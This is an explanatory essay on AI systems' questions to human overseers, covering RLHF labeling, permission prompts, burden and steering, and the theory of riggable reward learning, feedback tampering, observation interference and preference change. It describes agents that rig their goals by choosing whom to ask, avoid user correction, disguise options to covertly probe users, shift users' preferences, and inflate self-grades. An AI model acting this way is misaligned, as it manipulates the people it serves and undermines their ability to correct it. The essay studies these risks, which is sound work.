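# Which questions an AI system should avoid asking its human overseers

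## How AI systems put questions to people

Developers train and supervise AI systems partly by asking people questions, such as which of two answers is better or whether a text is harmful. The finished systems also ask questions, such as whether they may delete a file. Each such question or choice is a query, and the person who answers it is an overseer. Some overseers are labelers, who are paid to rate and compare material. Others are developers, and a great many are ordinary users.

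*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a task at the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot, for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and then chose the more harmful of two replies. The evaluation in *SHARD* (2026), a paper on training models to be both safe and helpful, used a milder form of this task, in which three crowdworkers per item, paid 12 dollars an hour, chose the more harmless reply or called a tie.

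If an AI system asks a user who is comparing delivery options, "You would prefer the faster option, right?", it is asking a leading question, one that suggests its own answer. The question isn't upsetting and can be answered in one word, but a user who has not yet weighed speed against price may well just agree.

A coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on someone's behalf, can stop dozens of times a day to ask whether it may run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine ones. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session,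 but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The exact numbers may not carry over to real projects, because the testers had no files of their own at stake and Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement for the prompts.

### From an answer to a behavior

Through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the labeler's choice can shape the behavior of a system that millions of people use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, and fine-tune it on good example answers. These examples are expensive, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so labelers make pairwise comparisons. Developers use the results to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. They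 then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. During this training, the reward model scores outputs in place of the labelers, including replies that no labeler ever saw.

The link between scores and choices is usually a formula from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. If the reward model gives reply A the score rA and reply B the score rB, then

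P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the probability that A is chosen over B is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), which is about 1/1.22, or 82%. In training, developers start with the choices and look for the scores that make them most probable.

Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, because only the gap between them matters. Comparisons can therefore show that one reply is better than another, but never that either is good. One of the two replies to the would-be bank robber would win even if both were terrible.

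A preference label records which option a person chose, but not why. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student wants small classes or a liberal arts education, not that the student likes names from early in the alphabet. The standard preference model instead treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason. A labeler may prefer a reply because it refuses to help with a robbery, but if that reply is also shorter and more polite, the label alone doesn't show which difference mattered.

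In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert similarly complains that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the effects of the labeler's culture and the interface. Even when labelers give graded answers, developers mostly reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. An early Anthropic interface had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so labelers who saw no difference between two replies still had to favor one, and the data recorded a preference they didn't have. Later training can amplify such errors because it steers the AI system toward whatever the reward model overrates.

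Human answers are no longer the only source of training signal. Liu and colleagues also cover AI judges, which are far cheaper than labelers, and automatic checks, which work well for mathematics and code. People are still needed, because automatic checks cannot assess tone or tact, and somebody has to test whether an AI judge's verdicts match those of humans. The crowdworkers in *SHARD* did this, and on helpfulness the AI judge matched their majority 76% of the time.

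### Who chooses the question

The designer of a labeling task sets the wording, the answer scale, and whether labelers can answer "tie." An algorithm may then pick the individual comparisons, which is called active query selection. Liu and colleagues review methods that choose the next comparison, and sometimes the next labeler, by how much the answer should improve the reward model. These methods favor close calls because a predictable answer adds little information. Close calls are plausibly also the most tiring to judge, but the selection rules in the survey measure information and don't account for how the labeler feels.

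The model in training also affects the query, because it often writes the options. Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week and gave the new versions to the crowdworkers. This improved both the data and the models, but it also meant that one week's answers helped determine what people compared the next week. Theorists call a learning process riggable if the learner's choice of questions can shift the conclusion it expects to reach. Whether a learner could exploit a loop of this kind in that way should be studied mathematically before it is tested by experiment.

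An AI agent may write both the questions it asks a user and the answers the user can choose from. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's model, Claude, generates up to four clarifying questions at a time, with two to four possible answers each. The developer's application displays these questions and cannot add its own to that flow. The user can choose only from Claude's answers unless the developer builds an "Other" box for free text.

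Many people who come to an AI system for help with something else, such as an email, briefly act as overseers by answering questions of this sort, without thinking of themselves as labelers. Google's AI Studio, a site for trying out the company's models, occasionally shows users two responses side by side and asks which one they prefer. Lambert gives an example of the same kind of comparison in ChatGPT.

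### Burden, distress, steering and manipulation

Burden is the time and effort that answering questions takes, and the fatigue it causes. It is easy to underestimate when looking at a single question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that work for the same person. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions are sensible, and both agents sit idle until the person answers. The paper's mathematical model assigns each question one penalty for the interruption and another for the answer, and adds a penalty for delay for every unfinished task. The paper proves that no ranking of questions worked out separately for each agent is optimal, so an agent cannot tell from its own uncertainty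 alone whether its question deserves the person's attention.

The content of a query can cause psychological distress. For *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test for language models, parents judged AI replies in scenarios that included grooming and sextortion. The organizers warned them beforehand. Bai and colleagues also warned their crowdworkers about upsetting content, and frequently invited them to switch to rating helpful answers. But because workers picked the worse reply at every turn, the conversations kept deteriorating. A warning lets people decline, but it does much less for someone who carries on because they need the work.

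Steering means making one answer more likely through a query's wording, options, order or timing, whether or not anyone intends it. The "right?" at the end of the delivery question is an example, and so is a scale without a midpoint. Manipulation is steering that serves the asker's objective by bypassing or exploiting the person's judgment. For example, a coding agent whose training rewards finished tasks might come to describe deletions as "tidying up" because people approve requests with that wording. This would be manipulation even if no engineer had planned it.

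Steering matters more because people often have no settled opinion to consult when they are asked a question. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever is salient at the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of behavioral research to argue that much feedback data consists of constructed preferences or of answers that reflect no opinion at all. In one dataset, an annotator rated the harmfulness of two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One got 100 out of 100 and the other got 0, although the requests differed mainly in technical phrasing.

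That is an extreme case. In the same data, about 71% of the ratings on pairs that the researchers considered equivalent agreed to within 15 points. But about 17% differed by more than 30 points, which is a lot of noise for judgments about harm. And if a person had no preference before being asked, better wording cannot reveal one.

A question can distort a user's recorded answer or change the user, and researchers have to detect these effects in different ways. Suppose a user agrees to faster delivery out of politeness but still cares about price as much as ever. The record is wrong, but a plainer question would probably expose the mistake. Now suppose an assistant brings up speed every day for a month, and the user gradually comes to care more about it. The record is accurate, and asking again would not reveal a problem, because the questions changed the preference they were supposed to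 measure. An experiment that compares two wordings in one sitting can detect the wrong record, but to detect the change in the user, researchers have to measure what people want, remember or do afterwards.

### The cost of not asking

Never asking is also risky, because the system then acts on its guesses and people lose the chance to say no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. One user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent found the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name without knowing whose it was.

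In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it later in the task to measure how much it helped. On one set of tasks where the goal was unclear, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 if the agent never got the information, 0.78 if it arrived a tenth of the way through, and 0.80 with full instructions. By 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped. When the missing information was a data source, supplying it very late led to a lower success rate than never supplying it (0.25 against 0.33). Because the researchers volunteered the information, these figures measure the value of an answer, not whether an agent would have asked a good question. In separate trials on simulated office work, three models that could ask questions did so in 52%, 23% and 0% of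 sessions. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the spread suggests that how often a system asks depends a lot on its training as well as the task.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant ask a question only if the expected improvement over acting at once outweighs the burden on the user. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure what a user wants, and a question that would settle it takes two minutes. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, guessing loses one minute on average, so the assistant should act without asking. If a wrong guess destroys forty hours of work, the average loss is four hours, so the assistant should ask. A question may also be unnecessary when the user can easily correct a wrong guess.

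Such calculations leave out some of a question's possible effects. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count the effort of reading a question and writing an answer, and the harm of receiving the wrong action, but they assume that no question can change the user's intent. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct. These calculations can easily include burden, and might include distress if someone could quantify it. Steering and manipulation are a worse problem because they distort the estimate of what the system learns by asking.

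The evidence on these harms takes very different forms. With mathematical models, researchers can prove when a system would gain by choosing its questions strategically, given certain assumptions, but not that any existing system does so. Controlled experiments can show that a wording or a set of options caused a change, though usually in volunteers and over a short time. Evidence of distress comes from questionnaires, clinical measures, workers' own accounts, investigations and court cases. The last three cover conditions that no laboratory would reproduce, but they can't be used to estimate how common those conditions are. Tests of alternative designs show whether fewer or gentler questions can teach a system as much. Observation of deployed assistants covers real use, but the company that sells the assistant often holds the data.

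## Theoretical results on systems that gain by choosing what to ask

An AI system that learns its goal from people's answers, and then earns reward according to that goal, may earn more by asking questions that lead to an easy goal. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when this happens and what is lost as a result in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for. The parent always answers either "banker" or "doctor", and the child permanently adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child earns a reward of 10 if its goal is banking and only 1 if it is medicine. A child that cares only about expected reward will ask whichever parent is more likely to say "banker".

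The child's initial beliefs, called a prior, determine whether one parent is more likely than the other to say it. Armstrong and colleagues work through three priors.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
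| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", its choice of whom to ask determines its career. It gets a reward of 10 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, and it learns nothing either way. If the parents always agree, the answer is fixed before the child asks, and asking either parent reveals it.

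The case with four equally likely pairs is harder to classify. The child has the same expectations of both parents, so it gains nothing on average by choosing between them. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's career still depends on which one it asks.

### The definitions in symbols

Let h be a complete history of everything the agent did and observed. Let π be its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, including questions. Let μ be a possible world (here, a pair of parents with fixed answers), and let ξ be the agent's prior over worlds. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every history. The learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) that R is the right goal after history h.

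The process is unriggable if the expected goal

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

comes out the same for every policy π, and stays independent of the policy from any later point in the interaction. Otherwise it is riggable. With only two goals, this means that the chance of ending up with "banker" is the same whatever the agent asks.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires a rule η that attaches goals to worlds instead of histories, such that

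P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

In words, the world settles the goal, and asking only helps the agent find out which world it is in.

A proof by contradiction shows that the case with four equally likely pairs fails this test. In one possible family, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking, although it could be living in this family, so η has to attach banking to this family. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of medicine, so η also has to attach medicine to this family, which is a contradiction because η can attach only one career to each family.

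In a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey tentatively suggested that an unriggable process is like a medical treatment with no average effect, and an uninfluenceable one is like a treatment with no effect on any individual. A drug that raises blood pressure in half the patients and lowers it equally in the other half has no average effect, but it affects every patient.

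Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that an agent can gain by manipulating how its goal is set, even when it can't change the probability of each goal. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that color. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it earns its reward when the other side wins. The chance that its goal is "white wins" is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is far easier than winning.

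The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. It also proves a partial converse: if the set of possible worlds is large enough, any unriggable process has the same expected goals as some uninfluenceable one. But that uninfluenceable process can require goals that nobody meant. In the four-pair example, to make the averages match, the family in which both parents say "banker" must be given the goal "one and a half times banking minus half of medicine".

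### Accepting a loss under every goal

Riggable processes can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it might have. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career results. Asking her is now worse for a future banker, who would get 9 instead of 10, and for a future doctor, who would get 0 instead of 1. The agent still asks her, because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker after asking her with the 1 it would get as a doctor after asking the father.

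Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that for every riggable process, some relabeling of the goals produces an agent that does. Relabeling changes which rewards each answer stands for, but not how the agent learns. So if a riggable process seems to cause no trouble, that may only be because of which goals happen to be easy.

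### What the trained agents did

The researchers also trained small agents in a gridworld of four by three squares. The father stands one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 if the goal is banking, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 if the goal is medicine, and every step subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent reaches determines its goal. If it asks neither, its goal stays an even mixture of banking and medicine.

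The agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action in each state. For comparison, the researchers trained a second agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, which they counted as the correct goal.

In one run, the agent already knew from its prior that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The comparison agent walked straight to the money and earned 9.9. The standard agent first walked to the mother, heard the answer it expected, and came back for the money, earning 9.5. It made this detour because its learning process counted her answer only after she had given it.

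In another run, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent's prior reflected this. The comparison agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The standard agent asked neither parent. Without an answer, its goal was still half banking, so it took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own goal but −0.1 by the goal that both parents would have given it.

When all four pairs of answers were equally likely, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2 on average, against 5.0 for the comparison agent, which made the longer trip to the mother. But whenever the parents disagreed, the standard agent pursued the wrong goal and earned −0.3, so its true average was 2.45. This result depends on the researchers' decision to count the mother as right. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent would have looked sensible. The case where the agent refused to ask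 is stronger evidence, because the parents agreed and the agent was wrong by either parent's standard.

One fault these runs suggest looking for in real systems is asking a question whose answer the system can already predict, because it needs the answer on record. Such a question takes effort from the overseer and teaches the system nothing. A coding agent's permission prompts look similar when users approve nearly all of them, but the developer imposes those prompts so that users can refuse the rare action they don't want.

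Another fault is choosing a convenient person to ask. A workplace agent might send its question to whichever colleague replies fastest, even though someone else owns the project. An agent's refusal to ask is harder to catch because the overseer sees no question. A list of forbidden questions wouldn't help, and a rule that only penalized asking would make the problem worse.

Even careful inquiry can be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's informal introduction to the paper, gives the example of an AI system that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It is told to work out which of two guards tells the truth and which one lies and, once it is sure, to ask the truthful guard and accept the answer. If it comes to expect the answer "cake", and death is easier to provide, it can stop investigating just short of certainty, or use the remaining time to force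 the guard to say "death".

By comparison, asking one guard at random straight away is a proper learning process, even though the guard may be lying, because the answer depends on something the system didn't control. The answer may still be the wrong thing to learn.

### A question that gives away its answer

In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that reveals a secret password to a user while nominally asking for it. Armstrong describes it in a 2018 blog post, *Rigging is a form of wireheading* ("wireheading" means that a system takes control of its own reward signal). A bot guards the private part of an online forum and earns reward for admitting users who have a right to enter. Users prove this right by typing the password, "Fidelio".

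The bot has no influence over who knows the password if it can only check what people type or send them one fixed message asking for it. If it can send any message, its best strategy is to tell everyone the password and then let them in. The bot still appears to be checking whether each user knows the password, but users know it because the bot told them.

A reader of the post replied that the real mistake was the reward, since knowing a password is a poor proxy for having permission to enter. That's fair, but an answer to a question is always a proxy for what the person wants. Asking "You would prefer the faster option, right?" is a little like sending the bot's message, because the asker supplies the answer and then treats hearing it back as evidence. Agents that write both their questions and the possible replies have the same freedom that made it possible to rig the bot's task. Whether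 they would use it depends on what their training rewards.

### The counterfactual remedy and its price

Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the agent's goal to an answer that the agent had no chance to affect. Their example is an agent told to maximize whatever reward function is written on a note in an envelope. If the instruction refers to a note placed there an hour ago, the process is uninfluenceable. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the note itself. The remedy is to refer to what someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but it can't learn from the forgery what the note would otherwise have said.

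The general recipe starts with a fixed default policy, which here takes the place of π. For every possible world, the designer defines the goal as whatever the original learning process would have produced under that default:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

This recipe turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. In the gridworld, the default was to walk to the mother. The comparison agent didn't have to make the trip when it could already predict her answer, so it avoided the pointless question. But the recipe gives a designer no way to determine which default is right. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been decisive instead.

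Requiring a learning process to be unriggable or uninfluenceable has serious drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable", yet developers and users rely on making such corrections. An uninfluenceable process also requires its designers to settle a great deal in advance, possibly including definitions of "asking" and "parent" that a machine can apply to the physical world.

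Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose a user reads an agent's first draft, realizes that the report needs a different structure, and asks for the change. If the default policy would never have produced a draft, the user would never have made this request, and the agent could disregard it.

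Armstrong's 2018 blog post *Reward function learning* describes anything that involves human feedback as generally influenceable and riggable. It suggests that designers might tolerate a little rigging in exchange for other benefits, if they could measure and control it. The 2020 paper ends with a similar hope for "almost unriggable" processes that people could still modify during use. That seems to me a more practical goal than eliminating rigging entirely, but neither work provides a measure of how much rigging is too much.

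### Feedback tampering

Everitt and colleagues study a closely related problem called feedback tampering, in which an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. They draw causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward. A path alone doesn't prove that the incentive exists, so these diagrams are more useful for ruling out an incentive than for establishing one. In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong argues that this framework and the one in the 2020 paper are essentially equivalent.

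The example is another gridworld, where the user wants diamonds but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

In a more careful design, the agent judges all future outcomes by its present reward function. If it also takes into account that a correction would change its later behavior, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The agent in the parents' gridworld also refused to ask, but it did so to avoid being given a less rewarding goal. This agent refuses because the answer would make it act against its present goal later.

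Everitt and colleagues consider two main solutions. One is to build an agent that plans as if its reward function will never change. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds, but it also has no particular reason to seek correction. The other is to build an uninfluenceable learner, for example one that treats the user's wishes as a fixed unknown and uses feedback only as evidence about them. If this agent trusts the user's feedback, it goes to the user as soon as possible. If it knows that another source is unreliable, it doesn't update on feedback from that source.

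That agent depends on a model of how people's answers relate to their wishes, which makes it a less ideal questioner than it looks. It never observes the wishes, so it can't learn this relation from its own data, and the designer has to supply it. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* makes the same point about updating in general: a system can't infer what people prefer from what they do without assuming how the two are related. A designer who assumes that people answer sincerely after careful thought will build a system that treats a tired user's "yes" as a considered answer.

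### What an uninfluenceable learner can still do to people

A learning process can be uninfluenceable and still be bad. *Reward function learning* gives the example of a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. "Do what the adult wants" can be uninfluenceable, but so can "do what the infant says" and "do the opposite of what the adult wants". A process that never learns anything is also uninfluenceable.

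An agent may also have reason to manipulate the person who answers its questions. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Koen Holtman imagines an agent whose fixed goal is to make its human teacher smile. No action can change the goal, so the learning process is unriggable, but the agent still has a strong reason to drug the teacher. Holtman argues that the definitions, which keep the agent from manipulating what it concludes about its goal, need further constraints to protect the teacher's mind.

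An uninfluenceable learner has no reason to push for a particular answer, but it may have a strong reason to get one. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about the user's preferences. So an agent could have no incentive to rig its learning and still ask questions that exhaust or distress people. The definitions include no penalty for such questions, so a designer would have to add one to the goal separately.

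In the comments under *Reward function learning*, one commenter proposed that a system should ask whatever question has the highest value of information. Armstrong objected that such a system might look for a series of questions that led people to endorse something terrible, such as a lobotomy followed by permanent drugged pleasure. The commenter replied that a question has little value if the system can already predict the answer. And if the system's beliefs obey the rule that nobody can expect to shift their own estimate in a chosen direction, it cannot expect any series of questions to do so.

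Armstrong answered that this rule is exactly what "unriggable" means, and the two ideas are similar. Choosing questions for their information is safer than choosing them for the reward that follows, but only if the system's model of the answers is sound. Armstrong still objects that asking people questions can also lead them to form new preferences, and that nobody can cleanly separate this from learning about their old ones.

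### How far the results reach

The theory assumes an agent that pursues its goal while still learning what the goal is. It also assumes that the agent knows the relevant probabilities, so it can foresee how each answer would change its goal. How well these assumptions fit an AI system depends on how developers train it.

These results don't apply well to training on a fixed dataset. In the simplest form of RLHF, labelers finish their comparisons before the language model starts training against the reward model, so nothing the model writes can change those answers. The model can still exploit mistakes in the reward model, which is a serious but separate problem. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form when data collection and learning happen in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work.

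Repeated rounds of training, like Anthropic's weekly retraining, are an intermediate case, because each model influences the next reward model. But training rewards each model for scoring well with the current reward model, not for making the next one easier to score well with. To rig the process deliberately, a model would have to anticipate later rounds and have goals that depend on how they turn out.

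The theorems are a much closer fit for agents that learn during use. A page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, notes that designers can often keep learning and acting apart, but not if they want a system to question its users when it is uncertain. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton in which users give feedback while an agent learns, such as how satisfied they are, and the agent's reward function adapts to it. The agent's own behavior would then affect the feedback that defines its reward, which is close to the situation in the theorems.

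Whether an agent can gain by asking leading questions depends on how its developers score its work. If they compare the finished work with a specification written before the task began, a leading question gains the agent nothing, because the answer doesn't change the specification. If they instead score the work by whether it matches what the user said along the way, an agent can make its task easier by asking "Is it all right to skip the tests?" and getting a "yes". Training on the second kind of score could reward such questions even if the user would never have raised the idea.

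An agent might not need much foresight to gain by choosing what to ask. The gridworld agents had only 36 possible states and learned their habits by trial and error, without anything like a plan to deceive. Everitt and colleagues also do not settle whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning. But the gridworld had only twelve squares, and asking was one of a few possible moves, so the agents' habits are weak evidence about an assistant that can phrase a question in countless ways.

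*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) found a related weakness in language models, which inflated their own grades when those grades determined their reward. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, but the models remained overconfident. The models graded themselves instead of questioning a person, so the experiment shows that language models can learn to exploit a signal they control, but not that they do so through their choice of questions. The paper also cautions that separation may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, which could inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it.

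## Theoretical results on helpful systems and changing preferences

Unlike a riggable learner, an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants has no reason to steer its learning toward an easier goal. It can still have a reason to mislead the user, because people sometimes reveal more about their wishes when they are misled about a choice than when they see it accurately. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for an idealized assistant in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025).

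In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant earn the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the assistant has to infer this from the person's actions. In the partially observable version, each sees only part of the world, and the assistant's actions can affect what the person sees.

Observation interference means giving the person less information than the assistant could have given by another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. To compare two signals, Emmons and colleagues use a standard test. Signal P̂ is at most as informative as signal P if some rule F, possibly a random one, turns P into P̂ without any knowledge of the true state s:

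if X ~ P(· | s), then F(X) ~ P̂(· | s), for every state s

Anyone who knows the exact temperature can work out whether it is above freezing, but the reverse is not true. An assistant is interfering if it shows only "above freezing" when it could just as easily show the exact temperature.

### A false option that reveals a real preference

In the paper's main example of a covert query, a user has to run a job on one of two machines in a computing cluster. Some machines specialize in graphics processors (GPUs) and others in ordinary processors (CPUs), which are made by either Intel or AMD. The user cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD, but the assistant knows neither preference. It watches the user choose, and later has to pick a GPU or a CPU machine for another job on the user's behalf.

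Suppose both machines on offer are CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD. If the assistant shows them as they are, the user picks the preferred brand and the assistant learns nothing about whether the user prefers GPUs. If the assistant instead makes one of them look like a GPU machine, the user's choice reveals that preference, which will matter later, but the user may end up with the wrong brand of CPU.

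Getting the preferred brand in the first choice is worth 1, and getting the right type of machine in the second is worth 10. If the assistant starts with no information about either preference, the expected rewards are as follows.

| What happens | First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows the true options | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
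| The assistant shows the true options and the user states the preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The disguise helps only because the user acts naively, picking whatever is best right now. A user who played the whole game optimally could use the choice as a code, choosing the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs". That also earns 10.5 on average, without any false labels. But the user and the system would have to agree on the code beforehand, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible.

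Telling the assistant works better than either. The paper proves that if the person and the assistant can send each other unlimited free messages, they always have an optimal strategy in which the assistant never interferes and the person can take what they see at face value. But if only the assistant can send messages, the motive for the disguise remains. An interface where a coding agent can explain itself at length, but the user can only click "allow" or "deny", is close to that one-way case.

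Real messages also take time and effort. Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant that makes many decisions and would annoy the user by asking about each one. In the example, the disguise works better than asking if a question lowers the user's score by more than half a point. So a designer who penalizes an assistant for interrupting people, but not for misleading them, may give it a reason to test them covertly. A shopping assistant might list a sold-out product to see whether the shopper would pick it. An honest hypothetical, such as "If a GPU machine were free, would you want it?", would usually get the same information with one short question.

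The paper avoids the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, even when the assistant interferes. Few real users know that policy, and most would believe the false label. The example also includes no penalty for angering a user who finds out.

### Two other reasons to hide information

An assistant may also interfere because it knows something that it has no other way to communicate. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's other software. If all it can do is remove items from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. A user who knows this policy can then infer that the remaining versions are compatible. If the assistant can tell the user which versions work, it doesn't need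 to remove any.

The remaining motive is human error. In one example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The manual page gives the exact advantage of the better setting, which is equally likely to be 1 or 7, while a summary shows only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the gap between options is small. Under that assumption, the user earns about 3.86 on average with the manual and about 3.93 with the summary. The difference is tiny and depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes.

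In a simulation with five products, the effect was larger. When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice for the shopper. With more careful shoppers, hiding too many products wasted knowledge that only the shoppers had. An agent that writes a short menu of answers for a tired user faces the same tradeoff, and the user can't see which answers the agent left out.

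### A person whose preferences change

The user in the cluster example has the same preferences throughout. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a system can change a user's preferences.

They start from a Markov decision process, the usual model of step-by-step decisions, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds a set of cognitive states, written θ. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person judges the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the rule

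T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

gives the probability that action a_t, taken in state s_t with a person in cognitive state θ_t, leads to a particular new state of the world and of the person. One action can therefore get very different scores, depending on which version of the person is scoring it.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Bob initially scores the content at −100 and being left alone at 10. But the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing it, he returns to his original outlook.

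Now suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at that moment:

Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Over H steps, showing him the content every time gives a total reward of −100 + 100(H − 1), and leaving him alone gives 10H. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, they are 100 and 30, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the advantage of doing so grows with each further step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

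An obvious fix is to score everything by Bob's initial preferences. This protects the original Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. Even if he drifted away from conspiracy theories by chance, the system would pull him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a locked-in Bob would express the same preferences again.

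Relying on initial preferences can even push a person away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, but he then finds that he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only the earlier Derek's scores.

A shorter planning horizon would save Bob, but it isn't a general solution. Clickbait attracts people immediately and disappoints them later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

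### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person scores the results. They find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward the system for making people easier to please |
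| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often leaves nothing to do |
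| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later steps | Still favors clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
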